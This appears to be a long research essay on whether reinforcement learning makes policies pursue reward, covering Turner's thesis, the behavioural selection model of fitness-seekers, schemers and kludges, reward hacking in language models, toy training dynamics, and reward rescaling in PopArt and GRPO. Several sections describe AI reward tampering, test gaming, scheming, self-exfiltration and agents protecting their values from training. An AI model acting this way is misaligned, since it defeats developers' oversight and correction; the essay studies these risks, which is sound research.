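Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward itself. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching goals and for reaching red objects. So selecting for high reward doesn't necessarily produce a policy that aims for it, because selection alone doesn't determine a policy's aims. The argument doesn't show that a policy that aims for reward is unlikely, and it applies only while reward and whatever accompanies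 it always occur together.

### Actions the policy never tries

The exploration argument is that a policy-gradient update can directly strengthen only actions that the policy has taken. If the robot never presses its own reward button during training, no update strengthens that action, however high the reward would have been. Suppose it would press the button once in a million episodes. Over 100,000 episodes, the chance of at least one press is about 10%. Over ten million episodes, it would press the button about ten times, and the updates could make the presses more frequent. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands what pressing it would do.

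Some theorems seem to rule out Turner's view, because they guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest return. Turner discusses value iteration, which keeps an estimated value for every state and repeatedly updates it from the estimates for neighbouring states. If a state ten steps away yields a reward of 100, a discount factor of 0.99 means it adds about 90 to the value of the current state, and the resulting policy leads there. Turner jokes that an algorithm with this guarantee could force you to cross the world to take cocaine.

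But value iteration already has a complete description of the environment, so it doesn't need to explore. The standard guarantee for Q-learning, which learns such a table from experience, requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. A robot couldn't do this, because trying everything even once would soon destroy it. Turner is right that we can infer little from these theorems about large networks in the real world. But the theorems don't support his view either, since a policy can learn to pursue reward without finding the best possible strategy.

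Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target* that training a system that understands the world well should favour choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded, because this will tend to score better than trying to complete the task. He thought incomplete exploration could prevent this only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden added that a model trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will like most, and that it can learn this without discovering anything as exotic as a reward button.

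Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might learn as brains do, replied that the order of events in training matters. Early on, reward and task completion may coincide so closely that the agent comes to want to complete the task, to get the reward, or both. If it wants to complete the task and is clever enough, it may avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Other features of training, such as penalties on complicated solutions, could also favour the policy with the slightly lower score.

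In a story that Turner approved, an agent first learns to be honest. When it realises that tricking people would earn approval, it avoids such actions so that training can't reinforce them. Daniel Filan doubted that this would last, because training in a complicated environment also reinforces trying new things in case they turn out well. Turner thought the agent would learn to try new things except those likely to corrupt its values.

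Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed a different way an agent could come to pursue reward. An agent that can see its reward as an input might consider trying to increase it. Even if it decided not to, an update could make it slightly more likely to decide otherwise next time. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, objected that policy gradients can't do this, because if the agent never decides to try, there is no rewarded decision to strengthen. Oliver Sourbut agreed, but added that a change learned elsewhere can generalise to an action the agent has never tried.

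That qualification matters because the exploration argument works well for a rare, dramatic act like seizing a button, but much less well for a general habit of anticipating the grader. A policy can show that habit to a small degree in almost every episode, and if slightly more anticipation brings slightly more reward, training can strengthen it step by step.

### Learners inside learners

In September 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay's claims to model-free policy-gradient methods. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues that the thesis fails even with this restriction, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that learns to pursue reward.

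In his example, a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which gives a reward more often. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the better lever, the left one, and keeps pulling it if the levers are swapped after training. A recurrent network, which has a memory, is trained in the same way, except that the levers are swapped from time to time during training and the network receives its past rewards as input. If the levers are swapped after training, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches to the other, even though its parameters are frozen.

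This is what a good statistician would do. Suppose the levers pay 80% and 20% of the time, and there is a one in a thousand chance that they have just been swapped. A failure on the lever that had been paying 80% is four times as likely if they have been swapped, so five failures in a row multiply the odds of a swap by 4⁵ = 1,024 and make it slightly more likely than not. Branwen adds that if the network also had an input showing which lever was currently better, it could learn to switch without failing first.

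The example shows that a policy trained with a model-free algorithm can still pursue reward. Turner allowed for this in his original essay, where he wrote that some kind of training might produce reward optimisers. The example is less informative about what such a network values, because its task is to collect payouts and so never conflicts with pursuing reward. Unlike the Atari network, it also receives its rewards as input, as agents that learn in context often do.

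### Programs that search for reward

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, is a harder case for Turner because it plans. It simulates many continuations of a game, uses a neural network to estimate how good the resulting positions are, and picks the move with the best search results. Turner denies that this makes reward its target, because the search aims at whatever the network rates highly, and the network learned its ratings in past training. He would agree that the program optimised reward if its performance came mostly from searching directly on the reward signal.

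Branwen regards the network as a shortcut for the search. With enough search, the program would reach the end of every line of play, and the true results would override the network's mistakes. He points out that Go programs of this type give up territory when they are ahead, because they maximise the chance of winning rather than the margin of victory.

Each description fits part of the program. If someone changed the search code after training so that a loss counted as a win, AlphaZero would try to lose near the end of a game, where the search reaches final positions, but it would still try to win in the opening, where it depends on the network's estimates. Turner suggests that the key factor is how much of the computation comes from search at run time. But even a perfect search wouldn't lead AlphaZero to tamper with its reward, because its model of the world contains only the board.

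### The training process and the trained policy

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, showed a slide at an alignment workshop that Turner took to say that reinforcement learning trains agents to maximise reward. By Turner's account, Bengio was incredulous when he disagreed. A commenter suggested that they were discussing different claims, since Bengio might have meant that training selects for a policy with high reward, while Turner was denying that the policy itself seeks reward. Turner replied that Bengio had clearly been talking about how trained policies behave in new situations, and that Bengio's next slide cited Cohen's paper on reward tampering. He also said that Bengio later seemed to back down, though not in a way that matched the slides.

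We have only Turner's side of this exchange, so it's hard to say what Bengio believed. If he relied on Cohen's paper, he had an argument with explicit assumptions about the agent, rather than a conclusion inferred from the definition of reinforcement learning alone. AI researcher Richard Ngo recommends always specifying whether one means the algorithm's target or the policy's target. He predicted that most reinforcement learning researchers would give sensible answers to questions that made this distinction.

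Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, said the paper had already distinguished the training system's objective from the learned policy's. Turner thought it was still a mistake to call reward the training system's "objective" at all. Van Merwijk saw this as a difference in terminology, since both sides agreed that reward affects a policy only through updates. He seems to be right about how policies behave. The choice of word matters more to developers, who might otherwise look for a reward that would be safe to maximise when they should be asking what each reward will teach.

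Turner objects to the word "agent" for similar reasons. He compares using it for every trained network to a detective calling one of the suspects "the criminal". The word "policy" leaves open whether the network plans towards a goal. Researchers were already calling policies agents by 1995, long before they could have studied what large neural networks learn, so the name doesn't show that reinforcement learning produces goal-directed systems. A system trained without reinforcement learning may still have goals, since a network trained only to predict text could also learn to plan.

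Some readers thought the new term would cause its own confusion. In AlphaZero, for example, "policy network" refers to one component, while the program's full policy includes the search. Another reader suggested that reinforcement learning should be expected to produce more goal-directedness than text prediction, because text prediction corrects a network at every word, while a reward may come only after a long series of actions, leaving the network more room to develop its own goals. Turner leans towards thinking that reinforcement learning can make a pretrained model combine its abilities to pursue goals, but he treats this as an empirical question.

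### Byrnes on agents that keep learning

Byrnes agrees with Turner that reward doesn't have to become the goal. In 2022 he suggested that the essay should claim only that agents won't necessarily pursue reward, not that they won't pursue it at all. But he is much more pessimistic than Turner about what happens next, partly because he expects future AI to be a different kind of system, one that uses a form of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. Such a system has a model that predicts the results of its plans and a critic, trained on rewards, that estimates how good those results would be. It carries out plans the critic rates highly, and the results train the critic further.

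In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes considers rewards that depend only on what an AI visibly does or on the state of the world, as nearly all rewards in use do. Such rewards are the same whether an AI didn't lie or lied and got away with it, so punishment teaches the AI to dislike getting caught, while undetected rule-breaking is still rewarded. He doubts that setting traps would help much, because an AI that fell for one would learn to recognise traps, much as someone who buys a bad scone learns to choose more carefully but still likes scones.

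This argument holds even if the AI isn't a reward optimiser. Byrnes expects the AI to want only to impress whoever grades its scientific paper, but he allows that it might want to write a good one. Either way, it could benefit from secretly sending a copy of itself out of the laboratory to gather resources. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive, because training often fails to find strategies that would earn more reward.

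Turner uses humans as evidence that reinforcement learning can produce values other than reward. Byrnes thinks the comparison is misleading, because the human brain's reward system responds partly to a person's own thoughts, especially about other people. If he is right, people could learn honesty in a way that an AI trained on visible behaviour could not. His argument depends on his own theory of the brain, which is a conjecture.

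In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes applies the same reasoning to a proposal by Silver and Sutton, who hope to steer agents that learn mostly from experience towards whatever users want. He predicts that such an agent would cooperate only as long as cooperation served its interests. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he predicts the same of superintelligence in general, unless someone invents new techniques to prevent it. The argument fits current language models less well because they got most of their abilities from predicting text, but Byrnes expects further reinforcement learning to dilute the good behaviour they picked up that way.

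### Reward hacking in language models

Turner returned to his thesis in *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target* (2025). Language models often cheat on programming tasks, for example by writing the expected test results into their code. Turner calls this specification gaming, which means satisfying the task as specified in an unintended way. He reserves "reward optimisation" for trying to raise the reward for its own sake.

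Turner cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner's view predicts such a low rate, but a model that wanted high scores and had easier ways to get them might have tampered just as rarely. Turner acknowledges that tests of tampering don't cover other kinds of reward optimisation. Even a model that writes about getting a higher reward may be using the word loosely, or repeating something it has read about AI.

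Readers also questioned where he draws the line. In one case, someone told a model to make a program run faster, and it changed the timer to report zero seconds. One commenter classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, although changing it may look like tampering with the reward. By that standard, Cohen's agent with the piece of paper is also only manipulating an input, yet it does so to get reward, so what a system interferes with is a poor guide to why it interferes.

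In 2022 Turner argued that an agent would learn to care about other things before it knew what reward was. He now accepts that this argument fails for language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen, and may have picked up the idea that clever AIs always want reward. He considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

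### Predictions that set the view apart

Turner has stated what would prove him wrong. A system would have to choose reward without task completion over task completion without reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, after ordinary reinforcement learning and without instructions to maximise reward. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. This condition makes the prediction harder to disprove than it looks, because a model that always wrote whatever it predicted its grader would reward, but never tried to influence the reward signal, wouldn't count. He also predicts that no one will show the same result in a model that wasn't trained on text about AI, or show in some other way that reinforcement learning alone produced it.

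A test with small agents could distinguish Turner's view from Cohen's more clearly. Experimenters would train two equally capable agents on the same task, but let only one discover during training that pressing a button brings reward. They would then give both agents access to the button and explain what it does. Turner's view implies that the agent that never pressed it in training will mostly carry on with its task. Cohen's argument implies that both agents will try the button if they are good enough planners. Drexler's separation of levels is compatible with either result. The experimenters would have to check why an agent took control of the button, since Pope points out that it might do so to stop anyone from changing its values.

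The two views also differ on what happens as agents become more capable. Cohen expects them to get better at finding and securing the source of their reward. Turner expects an agent that understands its own training to turn down some rewards, because accepting them would change what it cares about.

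## The view that training on many tasks selects for reward-seeking

In Turner's example, an agent that earns reward by reaching a red goal may learn to want red objects, because the reward always comes with a red object. This is plausible if the agent trains on one task. But if it trains on a hundred tasks whose goals have different colours, wanting red objects helps on only a few, while working out what each task rewards helps on all of them. Some researchers therefore expect varied training to favour reward-seeking, even though they accept that reward changes a policy only through updates.

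### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed the behavioural selection model, a general way to reason about what training selects for. It treats a network as a collection of "cognitive patterns", such as goals, habits and rules of thumb, that compete to control its actions. When a pattern leads to actions that raise reward, updates strengthen the pattern and it gains influence over later behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore predict which patterns will come out of training by looking for those that lead to actions that strengthen the pattern itself.

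Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph of what an action can bring about. Reduced to a single chain, the graph for a programming task might look like this:

code passes its tests → grader gives a high score → reward → update strengthens the pattern → pattern influences the deployed system → long-term consequences

A pattern could aim at any point on this chain. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), Mallen sorts motives into three families by where they aim. "Fitness-seekers" want influence in deployment, or something just before it in the chain, such as reward. "Schemers" want something that comes after influence, such as long-term power, and pursue influence as a means to it. "Kludges" combine narrower motives from earlier in the chain, such as making tests pass and flattering the user, which together produce high-scoring behaviour.

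The best versions of the fitness-seeker, the schemer and the kludge score about equally well in training. If a faulty test accepts only a wrong answer, the fitness-seeker gives that answer because it will score well, the schemer because training might change it if it scored low, and the kludge because it has a habit of matching tests. Mallen therefore warns against treating reward hacking as proof of any one motive. After training, the kludge would probably keep its habits, while the fitness-seeker might act as though it were still in training and the schemer might look for ways to gain power.

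So far, the model matches Turner's view that selection for high reward does not determine the policy's aims. But Mallen thinks we can still say something about which aims are more likely, and that the variety of training tasks is one of the main considerations.

### The argument from diversity

The idea is older than the behavioural selection model. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI development, imagined a company training one model with human feedback on a wide range of tasks. She expected a capable model to "play the training game" by working out what earns high ratings and doing it. In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished models that do this because they want reward from models that do it as a means to something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) credits Carlsmith, among others, with the observation that tracking the grader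 brings high reward under almost any reward function. It also cites evidence that OpenAI's model o3 reasoned more about graders as its training progressed.

A language model might train on three kinds of task: writing code that has to pass tests, writing essays for a grader that scores confident prose highly, and replying to customers, where it earns more reward the sooner the customer stops writing. A habit of writing confidently helps with the essays but not with the code, and a habit of ending conversations quickly helps only with the customers. A tendency to work out what the grader is checking for and provide it can help with all three.

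Each time this general tendency raises a score, an update strengthens it. If the network uses the same parameters for it in every task, a success in coding also makes it more likely in essay writing. With a thousand kinds of task, one of them might strengthen a narrow habit, while all of them strengthen the general tendency somewhat. Mallen adds that training may favour simple solutions, and a single goal that applies everywhere is simpler than a thousand separate habits.

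Drexler used the variety of rewards to argue against the reward-seeking picture. On this view, the same variety makes reward-seeking more likely, because a motive to pursue whatever the grader rewards is more useful when a policy's tasks have no common goal. Both arguments can be right, since Drexler's is about what rewards mean to developers and this one is about what a policy learns from them.

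Training on varied tasks selects for reward-seeking only if the policy also has some idea of what a grader is, which a language model has and the *IMPALA* network lacked. *Demand characteristics* argues that training can amplify a language model's reasoning about what someone is testing merely because that reasoning precedes high-scoring answers, even if the model has no harmful goal.

Training on many tasks could also select for following instructions, a motive that applies as widely as reward-seeking. A sincere wish to help would be useful for writing code, writing essays and serving customers. Reward-seeking does better only where the grader rewards something other than what the user wanted, so the diversity argument is much stronger when grading is careless. Developers can also reduce this advantage with "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that exploiting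 the grader is acceptable. An obedient model can then earn the same reward without disobeying, and Mallen accepts that this could make well-intentioned motives nearly as successful as fitness-seeking.

### A toy model of the competition

*Physics of RL*, an essay from 2026, turns the argument into equations. It sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds, according to whether the model reasons about reward and acts on that reasoning. Expected reward in one environment is then

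R = p × S + (1 − p) × L

where p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, S is the average reward of such attempts, and L is the average reward of all the others. L stands for "local skill", meaning habits that work in that environment but may not carry over to others. At the start p is very small.

The model represents p, S and L by one parameter each, using the same curve that turned log-odds into a probability in the earlier two-choice example. Training pushes each parameter in the direction that raises R. Apart from factors for how easily each quantity is learned, the sizes of these pushes are

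- for p: p(1 − p)(S − L)
- for S: p × S(1 − S)
- for L: (1 − p) × L(1 − L)

The formula for p shows that reward-seeking grows only while it earns more than local skill does. The other two formulas show that each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it.

Suppose that reward-seeking attempts earn 0.6 on average and other attempts earn 0.3, but only 1% of attempts are reward-seeking (p = 0.01). The push on p is about 0.003, while the push on local skill is about 0.21, or 70 times as large. Local skill may well catch up before reward-seeking becomes common, and after that the updates no longer favour reward-seeking. In a single environment, reward-seeking can still become dominant if it starts with a large advantage and local skill improves slowly. It can also do so without that initial advantage if the model gets better at reward-seeking very quickly.

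Adding environments changes the outcome through transfer. *Physics of RL* assumes that reasoning about the grader in one environment makes it more likely in others, and that these effects add up. If half of each push on p carries over to every other environment and local skills don't carry over at all, then the push on p with N environments is 1 + (N − 1)/2 times as large as with one. At the start of training, it matches the push on local skill when N is about 140. If only one attempt in a thousand was reward-seeking to begin with, the same calculation gives an N of about 1,400.

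The essay's simulations show a similar pattern. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes to dominate, and the relationship is nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales. This also holds in a version with up to 10,000 environments, which differ in difficulty and where training transfers more between similar environments. However, the simulations scale the distances between environments to make the versions comparable, so only the slopes of the lines mean much. The results can't be used to estimate how many tasks a real language model would need.

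More importantly, the model assumes much of what critics would dispute. In the less uniform version, reward-seeking dominates as variety grows only if it earns more reward on average than local skill and transfers at least as well. The model also keeps the two skills separate, so learning to program doesn't make a reward-seeking programmer any better. That is unrealistic, but according to the essay, reward-seeking would win more easily if local skill improved reward-seeking attempts.

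One reader objected that the model ignores how much training it takes to learn a skill. If a reward-seeking system still needs skills specific to each environment, training might do better to improve those skills directly. A system can know that a test checks whether a list is in order, for example, without knowing how to sort one. The same reader pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely, though it isn't a form of reward-seeking. Varied training might therefore mostly strengthen general abilities like reasoning and planning, which can serve any motive.

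The model also counts an AI as reward-seeking whether it pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, so Mallen's schemers belong in the same group as his reward-seekers. It doesn't separate good behaviour from bad either. For example, a reward-seeking health assistant might suggest sensible exercise because it expects a good grader to approve.

*Physics of RL* proposes testing the equations on small language models, in which experimenters could give reward-seeking a known advantage. They would first measure how well reward-seeking transfers to tasks outside training. They would then train on increasingly large sets of tasks to test the equations' prediction that, with more tasks, reward-seeking takes over from lower starting levels. Existing large training runs would be much harder to use because nobody could isolate each assumption.

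### When several motives score equally well

If two motives earn the same reward, small differences at the start of training may determine which one the agent learns. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows this with a policy that chooses among three actions, two of which are equally good. The policy gradient changes each action's parameter by its probability times its advantage. Suppose the good actions have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and earn a reward of 1, while the bad one has a probability of 0.5 and earns 0. The average reward is 0.5, so both good actions have an advantage of 0.5, but the first one's parameter rises by 0.15 and the second's by only 0.10. With a step size of 1, the ratio between their probabilities rises from 1.5 to about 1.58, so the action that started out more likely increases its lead.

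*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds an even stronger effect in an analysis of GRPO, a common training method for language models that compares several answers to the same question. As long as the grader is more likely to accept a good answer than a bad one, the model eventually gives only the good answer that had the highest initial probability.

Geodesic's group applies the same mathematics to motives. In one simulation, an aligned motive and a misaligned one lead to success on the training task equally often, but the misaligned one usually leads to failure in a new situation outside training. Runs that start with different mixtures of the two motives look identical throughout training but behave differently in the new situation. If real training works like this, what a language model learns before reinforcement learning could matter more than how many tasks it is then trained on.

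This helps the intended motive only while the rewards are equal or nearly so. In another of Geodesic's simulations, honest attempts at a task earn 0.8 on average, because the model can solve only 80% of the problems, while cheating always earns 1. If cheating starts out rare, the policy first learns to make honest attempts, because they earn much more than failing. Once it makes them nearly every time, the average reward is about 0.8, and only cheating earns more. With enough training, the policy learns to cheat instead. At least in this simple setting, then, a good start can delay a more rewarding motive without preventing it from eventually replacing the intended one. The simulation has only one task, so it doesn't test whether training on varied tasks would speed up the change.

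Training on many tasks could also produce something other than a single general motive. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* describes three possible results of training that mixes or alternates between objectives: generalists, policies that behave differently depending on the context, and a continual turnover of strategies. If a model can easily tell coding from customer service, it could keep a separate set of habits for each. The argument that diverse training selects for reward-seeking depends on some pressure to share machinery across tasks, but a very large network may have room for many separate habits.

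### Counting possible goals

Carlsmith also discussed a counting argument for expecting schemers rather than reward-seekers. Almost any ambitious long-term goal would give a model a reason to score well in training, while relatively few goals amount to wanting reward itself. If training selects more or less at random among goals that lead to high scores, it would probably produce a schemer.

But counting goals is only informative if we know how likely training is to produce each one. If a million long-term goals each had a one in a trillion chance of arising, their combined chance would be one in a million. A single, simple goal of getting reward, with a one in a thousand chance, would then be a thousand times more likely than all of them together. Different probabilities could reverse the result. The count also depends on how finely we divide the goals, and if numbers alone mattered, we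 would surely expect training to produce kludges, because narrow motives can combine in so many ways.

Mallen's model doesn't rely on counting. He says that when motives are equally successful, which one training produces depends on "implicit priors", meaning anything else that makes one more likely than another. He thinks schemers are at a disadvantage because they must also reason that they should pursue reward only while it serves their long-term goal. If training never uses the part about when to stop, that part might disappear and leave a plain fitness-seeker. Kludges don't need this reasoning, but they are less simple than a single goal that applies in every situation. These are reasonable guesses about how networks learn, but they don't show how strong either tendency is, and Mallen says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all.

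### Motives close to reward

*Fitness-Seekers* also questions whether the agent would aim for reward itself. A simple goal that works on every task could equally be something next to reward in the causal graph, and Mallen sees no strong reason to single out reward.

An agent might instead care about the return from its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode, so without discounting every action in the episode has the same return, and an agent with this motive would behave just like one that wants reward for the whole episode. If rewards also arrive earlier, the two agents can behave differently, because the one that cares about the return from its current action has no reason to protect rewards it has already received. Mallen suspects that such an agent would be less likely to take over the world,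 because it would be very hard to do so with one action.

Another alternative to seeking reward is seeking influence over the deployed system, even when that means getting less reward. Training could favour this because many algorithms limit how far one update can change an action's probability, often to about 20%, so very high returns bring no more reinforcement than fairly high ones. A pattern that took risks to get an enormous return could then be reinforced less overall than one that aimed directly at being reinforced.

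Mallen describes an experiment, which he calls an honest test, that could distinguish some of these motives. Developers truthfully offer a model complete control of its own training inside an isolated container. A model that cares only about its current reward should set the reward to its maximum, even if it expects the developers to discard the model afterwards. A model that aims to be deployed should refuse, because accepting would reveal its aim. A well-behaved model should also refuse, so a refusal does little to distinguish the two. The test also works only if the model believes the offer, and training against the results could teach it not to believe such offers. Developers who keep removing models that fail may end up with models whose motives are harder to detect.

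This extension makes the diversity argument more plausible but less specific. The argument no longer depends on the policy having a precise concept of reward, since a vague wish to do well by whatever standard applies would be enough. But a policy that gives up reward to be deployed isn't a reward maximiser, even if it got as much reward as it could throughout training.

Mallen has since said that the behavioural selection model is most useful for the short to medium term. It leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives, which he thinks could matter more than selection. A wish for a high score on the current task gives little guidance to a system that has no current task, or one that could take control of its own grader. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, published in May 2026, he suggests that a more ambitious goal might then arise by chance in one copy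 of a model and spread to others through shared memory or continued learning. If so, a correct account of what training selected for could become outdated while the system is in use.

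## Whether rewards in multi-task training behave like utilities

In his Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler claims that rewards in multi-task training, unlike utilities, are "neither additive nor commensurate". Rewards are commensurate if a point in one task is always worth the same number of points in another. They are additive if their total measures how well a policy does overall. Drexler's claim conflicts with the argument from diversity, which treats reward as one thing that many tasks supply.

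Atari games are a good test because their designers never meant anyone to compare scores across games. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), the highest scores range from 10 in *Surround* to 89 million in *Video Pinball*.

### Clipping the scores

Larger scores cause larger updates, so a learning rate that suits one game can be useless in another. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) clipped positive rewards to 1 and negative rewards to −1 during training, which made it possible to use the same learning rate for all seven games. The paper still evaluated the agent on the real scores, and it warned that clipping could hurt performance because the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

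Clipping rewards can change what an agent learns to pursue. According to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016), a pellet in *Ms. Pac-Man* is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600, but each counts as 1 after clipping. An agent trained on clipped rewards showed no preference for ghosts, while one trained on the true scores learned to hunt them. In *Time Pilot*, the agent trained on true scores went straight for the mothership, which brought many points and the next level. The one trained on clipped rewards shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. The paper attributes this partly to discounting, because both agents took into account only the next dozen or so seconds.

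Clipping therefore changes which policy is best within a single game, and *Return-based Scaling* (2021) says that it makes *Bowling* and *Skiing* impossible to solve. For someone who regarded the score as a utility function, it would make little sense to make this change just so that the learning rate is easier to choose.

### How PopArt rescales each game

PopArt, the method that Hessel and colleagues used for their 57-game policy, keeps the true scores but rescales their effect on the updates. Van Hasselt's group had invented it for agents that each learned one game. In the multi-task version, the learner keeps two running averages for every game, one of the returns (μ) and one of the squared returns (ν). With each new batch of play, it moves both averages slightly towards the latest values. The spread of the returns is then

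σ = √(ν − μ²)

The network also has a separate value output for each game, which predicts the return in normalised units. If this output is n, the predicted return in points is σn + μ. The policy update becomes

θ ← θ + α · ((G − μ)/σ − n) · ∇ log π(a | s)

where G is the return that followed the action. Beating the prediction by one standard deviation now has the same weight in every game, whether that means ten points or ten thousand.

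A further step preserves what the network has already learned when μ and σ change. Suppose μ is 100, σ is 10 and n is 2, so the predicted return is 120. If μ then moves to 110 and σ to 20, the same n would give a prediction of 150. The learner therefore changes the weights and constant term of the value network's last layer so that n becomes 0.5 and the prediction stays at 120. This change makes the correction for every state at once.

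Hessel and colleagues tested the method on Atari and on DMLab-30, a set of 30 first-person tasks in a 3D world, including navigation, memory and laser tag. The Atari figures below are median human-normalised scores, and the DMLab figures are means, with each level's score capped at 100%.

| Training set-up | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, clipped rewards | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Atari, true scores | 0.3% | 107.0% |
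| DMLab-30, training levels | 60.6% | 73.5% |
| DMLab-30, test levels | 58.4% | 72.8% |

Hessel and colleagues tested whether the separate value outputs helped simply by making the network larger, by training a version that had them but did no rescaling. On Atari, this version did slightly worse than the original system, so the improvement came from the rescaling.

### An exchange rate that depends on skill

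Suppose returns have a spread of 500 in game A and 0.5 in game B. PopArt divides each game's returns by their spread, so one point in B counts as much as 1,000 in A. The policy then gets better at A, and its returns there become larger, with a spread of 5,000. One point in B now counts as much as 10,000 in A, although neither game has changed.

A person whose preferences changed like this would be easy to exploit. At first they would give up one point in B for 2,000 in A. Later they would give up 9,000 points in A to get the point in B back, losing 7,000 points in A overall. The trained policy can't make such trades, because each episode takes place in one game. The changing rate affects only how strongly the learner adjusts shared parameters in response to each game.

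In Hessel and colleagues' experiment, the average return that PopArt tracked rose above 2,500 in *Crazy Climber* but never went above 15 in *Bowling*. In *Crazy Climber* and *Q\*bert*, PopArt's statistics changed by several orders of magnitude during training. Developers couldn't have set the right scales in advance, because the scales depended on how well the policy was playing.

Unlike clipping, this rescaling preserves the order of policies within each game, because subtracting a constant from every return and dividing by a positive number doesn't change which policy has the higher expected return. Utilities can be rescaled in the same way, since their zero point and unit are arbitrary. But the relative size of the units matters when scores from two games are added together, and the scores alone don't determine it.

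The developers also didn't use a simple total as their own measure. The median human-normalised score doesn't rise when the policy improves at a game where it is already above the median, and the capped DMLab score doesn't count performance above human level. Both measures compare performance across tasks, but a point doesn't have a constant value in either.

*Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that several later Atari agents, including the then state-of-the-art Agent57, handled large scores with a fixed function that compresses large values instead of with PopArt. If the function were a square root, for example, going from 100 to 121 points would count as much as going from 0 to 1. The value of a point would then depend on how many points the agent could already expect.

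### Rescaling in language-model training

GRPO, the training method that compares several answers to the same question, has a similar adjustment built in. The advantage of each answer is

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If correct answers earned 100, the advantages would be the same. A developer therefore can't give a question more weight in training by increasing the reward for answering it correctly. If all eight answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the rewards cause no update.

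Here too, the weight depends on skill. In a group of eight answers, a correct answer has an advantage of about 2.65 if it is the only correct one, but only 0.38 if seven are correct. *SocialRL* (2026) shows that with large groups, the update is still the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by a positive factor. That factor can differ between questions.

A single answer can earn several rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained models to call software tools, with a reward of 0 or 1 for the right format and a reward between −3 and 3 for correctness. Developers usually add such rewards together and then apply GRPO. Liu and colleagues show that this loses information, using an example with two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. The advantages are the same if the second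 answer earns both rewards.

Their alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward separately before adding the results. The second case then gives −1.41 and +1.41. In their own experiments, GDPO raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another. Other work supports their diagnosis. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, notes that when developers add rewards before normalising them, the reward that varies most can dominate even if others have substantial weights.

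*BalCapRL* (2026) proves, however, that equal total rewards can lead to unequal updates with GDPO. Suppose that only the first of four answers is correct, only the second and third are short, and correctness and brevity each earn a reward of 1. The first three answers then have the same total reward. But because correctness is rarer than brevity in this group, the first answer has an advantage of about 0.73, while the second and third each have about 0.42, before a final rescaling across the batch. How much correctness counts relative to brevity therefore depends on the model's other answers in the group.

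Developers can give the rewards different weights, but Liu and colleagues found that this doesn't always set the intended priorities. If one objective is much easier, the model often improves on that one regardless of the weights. They recommend giving the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold, for instance by rewarding short answers only if they are correct. A wrong answer then earns nothing for being short, so the two rewards are no longer additive. *SAW* (2026) instead changes the weights during training. In one of its tests, which used equal weights, the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward was still changing.

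Setting rewards carefully may not control how much each task affects the model. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta et al., 2025) found that some tasks produced much larger gradients than others and so dominated the updates. These tasks didn't necessarily improve more, and differences in rewards or advantages didn't explain the imbalance. The size of a task's reward is therefore poor evidence of how much the task influences training, let alone how much the developer values it.

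### Fixed weights make one objective

All this supports Drexler's description of how developers treat rewards. But someone who thinks of training as maximising a utility function has a good reply. For any set of tasks, we can choose positive weights and add up the expected returns:

J(π) = w₁J₁(π) + w₂J₂(π) + …

A weighted sum of rewards from different tasks is a single objective, and the weights determine how much reward on one task makes up for a loss on another. Hessel and colleagues point out that we can treat many tasks as one larger environment whose state includes the current task. The weights may be arbitrary, but that doesn't stop the rewards from behaving like utilities, since many people's preferences are arbitrary too.

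The choice of weights may not matter. If the policy can tell the tasks apart and the network is large enough, it can play *Pong* well without playing *Ms. Pac-Man* worse. The policy with the highest weighted total is then the one that does as well as possible at every task. PopArt's changing exchange rate doesn't affect which policy is ideal, whether a point in B is worth 1,000 points in A or 10,000.

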